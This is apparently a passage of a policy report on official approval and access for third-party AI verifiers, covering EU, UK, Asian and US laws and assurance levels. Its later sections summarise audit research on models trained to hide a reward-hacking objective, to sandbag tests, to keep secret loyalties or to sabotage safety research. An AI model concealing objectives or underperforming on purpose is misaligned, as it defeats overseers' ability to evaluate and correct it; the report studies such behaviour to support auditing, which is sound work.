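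The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office most of the supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs assessment by a notified body, as an emotion-recognition product might, the developer applies to the Commission. The Commission then assigns a notified body to act on its behalf, and can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but because it doesn't choose the body, it can't as easily promise future business in return for a lenient result.

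### Britain's voluntary plan

Britain has no general law that requires outside verification of AI, and no authority licenses AI verifiers as a group. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, or accrediting the firms that employ them. It preferred to start with individuals because the standards for accrediting firms are still immature.

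The roadmap proposed forming a group of industry and professional bodies to write a code of ethics, a list of the skills verifiers need and guidance on the information they should receive from developers. It also announced an £11 million fund for new methods of checking AI. These measures do not require developers to hire verifiers or verifiers to register. An earlier government report, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain. Buyers have no official way to tell which of these firms are competent at testing a model.

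Medical devices are an exception. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices generally need outside approval, and the medicines regulator designates the British bodies that may give it. British approval is not valid in the EU, where a notified body must normally be established in a member state. This helps to explain why BSI, a British company, went to the Dutch accreditation council.

Approving individuals first makes sense if the main shortage is of skilled people, but it postpones the question of who is responsible when a firm softens a tester's conclusions.

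### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore also relies on voluntary testing, but it has gone further in approving testers, through the AI Verify Foundation's accreditation programme. Developers may use firms outside the programme or none. The government prepared for the programme with practical trials, including the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, in which 17 organisations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants learned that a system's final answers were often not enough to explain its failures, so testers also had to examine intermediate steps, such as which documents a chatbot had retrieved. An accreditation body can use such lessons to judge testers.

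Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, a company that offers "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring, must try to get it verified or certified beforehand, but does not have to succeed. Public bodies must give preference to verified or certified products, so companies that sell to the state have a commercial reason to obtain verification or certification. The science ministry supports verification bodies, but the act does not require them to hold a licence like the EU's designation. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing organisation, offered a voluntary certificate of AI trustworthiness before the act took effect. The act requires developers of the largest models to manage risks themselves and report the results to the ministry.

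In China, the provider of a generative AI service that is open to the public and could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Either way, the regulator decides whether to accept the filing, and its officials can test the service too. A private verifier's approval therefore matters much less than in Europe.

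China's national standard for these services also sets numerical limits that the AI Act lacks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A verifier can check these figures easily, but much of what counts as unacceptable is political, including content that the state regards as undermining its authority. A service could pass because it censors reliably, and the result would reveal little about whether it discriminates against job applicants or could help someone break into a network.

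## Official approval of verifiers in the United States

American lawmakers have so far kept mandatory outside audits separate from official approval of auditors, while the EU combines them for some biometric systems. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor but does not approve auditors, whereas California will approve auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. A bill in Congress would do both.

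The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. On 9 September the governor of California signed two companion laws. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), the American name for outside verifiers that a government designates or licenses. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets rules for AI auditors in general. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. Congress had not passed it when MLex (2026) reported on the Californian laws in September.

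| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo verification? | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Nobody | Large frontier developers, with an extra assessment for very large ones |
| Against what? | The act's rules on safety frameworks, disclosure and honesty | State law, or risk measures that the IVO proposes | The developer's own framework and, for very large developers, whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
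| By whom? | A competent third party | A registered auditor or an IVO | A competent third party and, for very large developers, a licensed IVO |
| Who approves the verifier? | Nobody | A state agency designates IVOs and registers auditors | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs, but nobody approves compliance auditors |
| Who sees the report? | The public and state officials, with redactions | The audited company | The public, with redactions, and federal officials in full |
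| What follows from failure? | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | The auditor can lose its registration or designation | Fines of up to $1 million a day, and possibly an emergency order |

### Illinois: compulsory audits, unapproved auditors

The Illinois law applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if the company and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before. From 2028, each such developer must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also hire an auditor every year. The state House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic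 supported the bill.

Law firms disagree about what the auditor must audit. DLA Piper (2026) writes that Illinois is the first state to require audits of AI models, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an annual audit of the developer's compliance. The statute supports Levi and colleagues. The audit covers everything in one section of the act. Besides the framework, the auditor must check that the developer published a report on each new model by its release, sent the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and made no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit need not cover the other sections, which include the 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and the protections for whistleblowers.

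The act does not require the auditor to test a model. If a company's framework calls for a biology test before each release but lets a vice-president approve the release whatever the result, the auditor could criticise the company's internal controls, which the report must assess in detail, but would probably have to conclude that the company had followed its framework.

The state keeps no list of auditors and issues no licences. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. No official could reject a developer's choice of an incompetent auditor in advance. The attorney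 general could only sue afterwards, arguing that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires.

State officials have no clear right to see the whole report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. If either asks for access to the report, the act again grants access "with redactions". The developer itself makes the redactions, removing what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify what it removed.

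Yet the Illinois General Assembly also exempted any unredacted report that these two bodies hold from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps voluntarily from a developer or through a court order. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist if a court asks for it. Until officials obtain the full report, they have to take the developer's word that a redacted passage contains a trade secret and not an unfavourable finding.

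A company commits an offence if it breaks its own framework, but not merely by receiving a bad report. An audit that records such a breach would therefore give the attorney general, the only person who can sue under the act, most of the evidence needed to do so. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and at most $3 million for each later one. The act gives no official the power to stop a release. The published summary may deter companies this large more than the fine does, because customers and investors will read it.

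### California: approved auditors, voluntary audits

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements for IVOs, the criteria for designating them, and the procedures for suspending or removing them. The bill sets no date for designating the first IVO. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is not controlled by the company it assesses. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

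Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will not decide how safe a system has to be. Two IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot and both keep their designation. An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it need not report what it found in any system. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the statute confirms that nobody has to engage an IVO to develop, deploy or operate AI in California.

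From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors, rather than developers, to register with the same agency before they offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a frontier developer has kept the promises SB 53 requires it to publish would presumably have to register, but a researcher who tests a model's hacking skills out of curiosity would not.

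To register, an auditor gives its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits against, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard procedure. It may redact trade secrets from the procedure, and it must explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The law does not require the agency to examine the auditor's staff, watch them work or test their proficiency, as an accreditation body might. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

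The law's rules of conduct are more demanding. An auditor may not check its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek work with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule, according to the bill's history on CalMatters. Licensed accountants must register too, but they may follow their own profession's rules on reporting and independence instead.

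The auditor delivers its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, which would help outside readers if the company released it. In New York, audit firms described clients who paid for a bias audit and then declined to post it, and a California company could do the same without violating AB 1405.

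The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors. The agency may investigate, and may remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. The law sets no fines, and its investigation procedure covers only registered auditors, so the state would need another law to punish an auditor that never registered.

In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that no California law yet required an independent audit of an AI system. Legislators had removed such requirements from several bills before passing them, including SB 53, an earlier version of which required an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Two bills then before the legislature would have required yearly audits of companion chatbot operators. If California adopts an audit requirement, it will already have a registry and rules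 of conduct for the auditors, whereas Illinois adopted its requirement first and depends on competent auditors being available by 2028.

### What an audit is worth in court

An early version of SB 813 gave developers a much stronger reason to seek verification. The attorney general would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, for renewable three-year terms. Each would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting its requirements. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care.

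A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant was careless. Under this presumption, the court would have started by assuming that the defendant had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to produce enough evidence to overturn that assumption. This is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence.

Legislators later removed the presumption, renamed the private bodies IVOs, and gave the job of designating them to a new state commission. By June 2026, the commission was also to write two tiers of standards. The lower tier would have covered compliance with state law, and the higher one would have let developers show that they substantially exceeded it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described IVOs at this stage as "super-auditors" who would apply the higher tier. The enacted law contains neither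 the commission nor the tiers.

The same committee's amendments introduced the clause that now governs lawsuits claiming that an AI system caused harm. Under this clause, an audit conducted under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This clause could help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to combine two medicines, and the user dies. If an IVO had asked the chatbot 3,000 questions about medicines and found no dangerous answers, the developer could cite the audit as evidence of care. If the IVO had found 12 dangerous answers and the developer released the chatbot anyway, the audit might be the family's best evidence. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, so ordinary rules of evidence would determine how much of the report a jury could read. A cautious company lawyer might conclude that it is safer not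 to commission an audit.

The best argument for the original presumption is that developers need some reward for taking the risk of verification if it is voluntary and a bad result can be used in court. But the presumption would have protected a developer even when the certifier had missed the fault that caused the injury, and developers would have looked for the certifier least likely to find anything. The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about systems that protect companies more than people seems to fit this version well. As long as nobody knows how often verifiers miss dangerous faults, it makes sense to let a court judge how good each audit was.

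Illinois does not protect audited developers from lawsuits. Its act gives injured people no new right to sue, but leaves their existing rights intact.

The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifier instead of the developer. If a frontier model caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Someone who suffered only property damage could not sue the IVO. Without some protection, a small non-profit could hardly accept the work, since one lawsuit over a billion-dollar accident would bankrupt it. But the immunity would also cover ordinary carelessness, for which the only serious penalty would be the loss of the IVO's licence.

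### The FRONTIER Act's licences

The bill sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A heavily funded start-up that has sold little could therefore be subject to the federal bill but exempt in Illinois.

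The bill would require every large developer to have an annual compliance audit, described in nearly the same words as in the Illinois act. The auditor would need no licence and would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough. This second review addresses the main weakness of auditing companies against their own promises.

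The bill also gives the IVO an extremely hard question to answer. Risk mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, but a 3% chance would raise the expected loss to $30 billion and the model would fail. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3% chance. The definition also does not cover who gets the benefits and who bears the risk, and an auditor has no special authority to settle that political question.

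An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections, and how its methods would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The duty to retain an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client. If no applicant met these conditions, very large developers would face only the compliance audit.

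The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that misled the government, departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This would give IVOs a good reason to report weaknesses, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable one for their own protection, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

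The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials see far more than Illinois officials can. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would still publish a redacted version, but the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could ask for the full report and the evidence behind it. The Under Secretary could also review redactions that seemed too broad. The bill is less consistent about compliance audits. One clause gives officials access to the redacted report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

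After an unfavourable report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it would do, and the IVO would then say whether it thought that was enough. The bill does not require the developer to make the recommended corrections, though later regulations could. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. The penalty for violating such an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

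In return, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. Illinois would probably have to abandon its audits, although a developer and the state might dispute whether an obligation already in force counts as new. California's two laws might survive because they place no duties on developers. New York City's rules on hiring tools should also survive, since they regulate employers and do not concern catastrophic risk.

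The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal document must impose audit requirements at least as strict as those in Illinois.

### Virginia and other states

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required the commission to study whether the state should create a framework for IVOs and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk existed, how well current methods could evaluate safeguards, and what a framework would cost. If it recommended a framework, it also had to examine whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme.

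This order of questions makes sense, because a licence is of little use if nobody can measure what the licensed firm is supposed to measure. Virginia's act describes IVOs as assessing AI against best practices for preventing "personal injury and property damage", the same two harms that California's abandoned presumption covered. Ohio has considered an IVO bill, and Connecticut has considered a pilot programme.

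Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and California's registry opens in 2029. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", which may be true of legislation but not of the audits themselves.

### Supporters and critics

The non-profit Alliance for Secure AI supported the Californian bills because nobody had reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. It particularly liked the planned commission, which could have updated safety standards faster than the legislature can amend a statute. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, wrote that the state would set the outcomes it wanted and accredited experts would verify that they were met. Both were describing the June version of SB 813. The enacted law keeps the accredited experts but omits most of the outcomes that the state would have set.

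The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also recorded objections from the California Chamber of Commerce, which argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that the bill did not make clear whether the commission's standards would be advisory or binding. These were reasonable criticisms, and the final law avoids both problems by having no commission and no state safety standards. But without such standards, people can learn little from a designation about what a favourable assessment means.

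TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to a "growing patchwork" of state frameworks that might contradict one another. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions and requirements in their laws on frontier developers, which somewhat weakens this objection. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The objection is stronger for IVOs, because a verifier might need separate approval in every state.

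Anthropic wants a stricter system. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft in a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He argued that qualified third parties should test the models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, and that the government should block the release of models that fail. The Illinois act does not require anyone to test a model or give anyone the power to block its release.

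Anthropic's accompanying policy framework would also have the evaluator, rather than the developer, publish a review of the developer's risk report and state whether the redactions were appropriate. It suggests that governments fund evaluators directly or through a common pool, so that no single developer pays for its own examination.

In November 2026, two months after the governor signed California's laws, Amodei added to these proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture",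 meaning industry shaping regulation for its own benefit.

The alleged motive is plausible. Anthropic would gain if expensive tests kept smaller competitors out of the market, and large companies can more easily spare staff to advise regulators. But the laws so far mostly exempt small companies, and Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large risk to take for a competitive advantage.

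The charge is more convincing where companies also control how the verification works, as they largely do in Illinois. There, the developer writes the framework, picks and pays the auditor, and redacts the report. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to use a licensed IVO but still let them choose which one. Neither state's laws nor the federal bill would have the government assign the verifier, whereas the European Commission itself assigns the notified body for some systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

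## Getting enough access to the system and the developer

Even an officially approved verifier can check only what the developer or the law lets it examine. Most outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can send a system inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued that this cannot support a serious audit. A black-box verifier can ask many questions and still miss one that would produce a harmful answer. It also often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

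White-box access covers the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and the calculations the model performs with them. A verifier with this access can compute which inputs are most likely to cause a failure and look for warning signs inside the model. The verifier can also briefly retrain the model to find out whether an ability is missing or suppressed. Casper and colleagues also asked for "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results.

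### What a verifier can ask for

| Access | A claim that a verifier cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| The public product | "The chatbot that customers use today refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent." |
| A version without safeguards | "Even someone who gets past our filters will learn nothing useful about nerve agents." |
| Internal reasoning | "The model's reasoning during the test never mentioned that it might be a test." |
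| Weights, or the ability to retrain the model | "A little retraining will not bring back the abilities we removed." |
| Training data | "The model had never seen the questions we used to measure its accuracy." |
| Logs | "Our monitors flagged 40 incidents in June, and an engineer reviewed each one within a day." |
| Staff | "No manager has pressed an engineer to skip a safety test." |
| Models used only inside the company | "Our unreleased coding model is no better at hacking than the public one." |

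For most systems, verifiers don't need everything on the list. For example, to run the test for gaps in employment, they need only the hiring tool as one employer has configured it and permission to submit altered résumés, and seeing the model's weights would add little.

Unequal access can make frontier models harder to compare. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at AISI, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 acted as it did. Models' reasoning is also becoming less informative. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they recognised the person they were talking to, but this is no longer visible in newer models.

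Auditors can easily overlook the developer's staff as a source. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". The comparison is exaggerated, but employees know which documents matter.

A company may use its strongest model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe this internal use as a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI.

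### A model with a hidden objective

A year after Casper and colleagues published their argument, an experiment led by Anthropic offered some evidence for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model the objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even if this made its answers worse. Reward models are programs that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented articles describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and to conceal the objective when asked. The model also exploited some flaws that appeared only in the articles, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just specific habits.

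Four teams that knew nothing about the objective had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

Between them, the successful teams provoked odd behaviour in conversation, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. For example, a feature that is active when the model adds chocolate to a recipe may also be active on text about reward models. Searching the training data for such text then turns up the invented articles.

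The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but one failed team is a very small sample. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The data probably helped a lot, because they contained articles that described the flaws outright.

In a follow-up, the researchers found a much simpler method, which was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The text it produced revealed what it had learned to conceal when speaking as the assistant. This method works without access to the weights, but it requires more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows.

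### Later tests of auditors and their tools

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same puzzle to an AI agent. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. Pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%. An automated auditor could therefore help produce leads, but a single clean report from one would be very weak evidence.

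*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, tested auditing tools more broadly, on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and would not disclose it when asked. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, sometimes helped, but the investigating agent did best with black-box tools, particularly ones that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well alone did not help the agent. These results count against a simple rule that white-box access is better than black-box access, at least while auditors are still learning to use what they find inside a model.

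*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from AISI, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. The sandbagging models imitated weaker models well enough to defeat black-box methods. Retraining worked much better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to restore full performance. But retraining sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

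Planted flaws differ from natural ones in ways that probably make these success rates too optimistic. A natural flaw rarely comes with training documents that describe it, and the AuditBench researchers found that models trained on such documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow subject changes its internal activity even when it reads unrelated text, and that researchers can use the change to identify the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakens the trace. On the other hand, researchers trained many of the audited models to conceal their flaws, whereas most natural flaws are accidents that nobody has tried to hide.

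Together, the experiments suggest that a verifier should first ask for versions of the model without safeguards, full control over the input, raw reasoning, training data and permission to retrain the model. A developer can provide all of this without letting the weights leave its servers.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

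AAL-1, or limited assurance, takes between a few weeks and a few months. The verifier queries several versions of one system, reads its reasoning, switches filters on and off, and interviews a few key staff. It accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The verifier could not rule out abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, or company practices that differ from its documents. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000, and they recommend this level as the minimum for frontier AI in general.

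An audit at AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The verifier gets some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments. It can remove every safeguard, and it repeats some of the company's tests. It might conclude, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. The audit should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a training run that the company kept secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which they suggest could be defined, for example, as companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

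AAL-3 provides high assurance through an engagement lasting several years. The verifier has white-box access to every model, can examine any decision, and reads internal messages about safety as they are written. Somebody other than the developer pays, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports. The verifier could then conclude that the developer had not done any undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, barring extremely sophisticated deception.

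At AAL-4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams monitor the company continuously, inspect buildings at short notice, test chips for tampering and use cryptographic records of what the chips ran. Their conclusion should hold even against a determined and well-funded cheat. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need this level.

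They do not yet recommend requiring AAL-3 or AAL-4 of anyone, because neither was feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They want the leading companies to run pilots first, and expect either level to cost several million dollars a year.

The levels make it harder to pass off a short test as a thorough one. But each level combines time and access, and a verifier may have deep access for six weeks or shallow access for two years. The verifier should list what it saw and what access the developer refused, and use the level only as shorthand.

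### Legal routes to access

Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies the clearest right of access. Where relevant, a notified body assessing face-recognition software may have full access to the training, validation and testing data its work requires, through a remote connection if appropriate. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons for its request and has already tried all other reasonable means of checking the system and found them insufficient.

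This order makes sense for face recognition, because good test photographs will reveal most errors. It would work badly for a model with a concealed flaw. If all the tests looked clean, the verifier would struggle to show that they were insufficient, even though this is when it would most need to look inside the model. In practice the problem is limited for now, because the Commission, not notified bodies, has the power to demand access to general-purpose models.

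Annex VII also does not help anyone check a hiring tool, because the developer does its own compliance assessment. The legal route for checking these tools is through the market surveillance authorities, which can demand the documentation and data behind any high-risk system and, under conditions much like those in Annex VII, its source code.

Most other verifiers depend on a contract for access. A good contract specifies each item of access, how the verifier can request more, who settles disputes and what the verifier may publish about a refusal. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company withholds something without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide does best by refusing access. Deployers can use contracts too. An employer buying a hiring tool could require the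 vendor to accept test applications from the employer's auditor, which is much easier to negotiate before the sale.

Outsiders with no contract need legal protection instead. In the United States, researchers who wanted to test job sites with fictitious profiles brought a case, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms of use is not a crime under the main anti-hacking law. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Research on bias may not count as security research, though, and neither the ruling nor the policy prevents a company from suing for breach of contract or closing a researcher's account.

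*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow rules on disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Brundage and colleagues support this kind of targeted protection for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. They also warn against a liability gap, in which nobody is liable for harm that careless research causes. A safe harbour seems easy to offer and worth having, but it protects only people who can already reach the system, and it does not give them access to a company's logs or internal models.

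### Developers' objections

Access does carry risks, and developers most often worry about trade secrets, especially since the same few verifiers also work for their competitors. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it only by codename. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict.

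The theft of weights would do more lasting damage, because a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model indefinitely. Verifiers are targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send anyone a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse access altogether, because a verifier can run its tests on the developer's servers or work in a secure room on company laptops.

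Remote queries can also protect personal data. A hiring tool's auditor can send its calculation to the employer's computer and receive only the totals, instead of taking a copy of 50,000 job applications. The employer should withhold totals for very small groups, since a selection rate for two people could reveal what happened to each of them. Some checks still require a person to read individual applications, and the verifier needs a lawful basis and strict limits on copying for those checks.

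The hardest objection to giving testers access is that a successful test may leave the tester with working instructions for a weapon. Vetting staff and restricting who can read the results reduce this risk. The tests can be hazardous too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that outside cyber evaluators work with reduced safeguards, and that cyber tests push models to probe their surroundings and work around obstacles. The company applies its security practices in full to partners who run such tests in their own environments.

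Verifiers have secrets to protect as well, chiefly their test questions. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a trial by AVERI that protected both sides' secrets. Both sides first approved the code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI's encrypted questions then entered a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even its operator cannot read. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The trial largely answers the objection about secrecy for tests of this type, but it was still a black-box test because AVERI saw only the model's outputs.

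### Employee-like access since September 2026

OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model is not enough, partly because serious harm can occur during internal use, long before release. Apollo, a former non-profit that is now a company, studies whether models deceive their developers. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which arose much earlier in development than any final test. Apollo also argues that much of the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, and that models may recognise tests.

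Outsiders had obtained some deeper access by then. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

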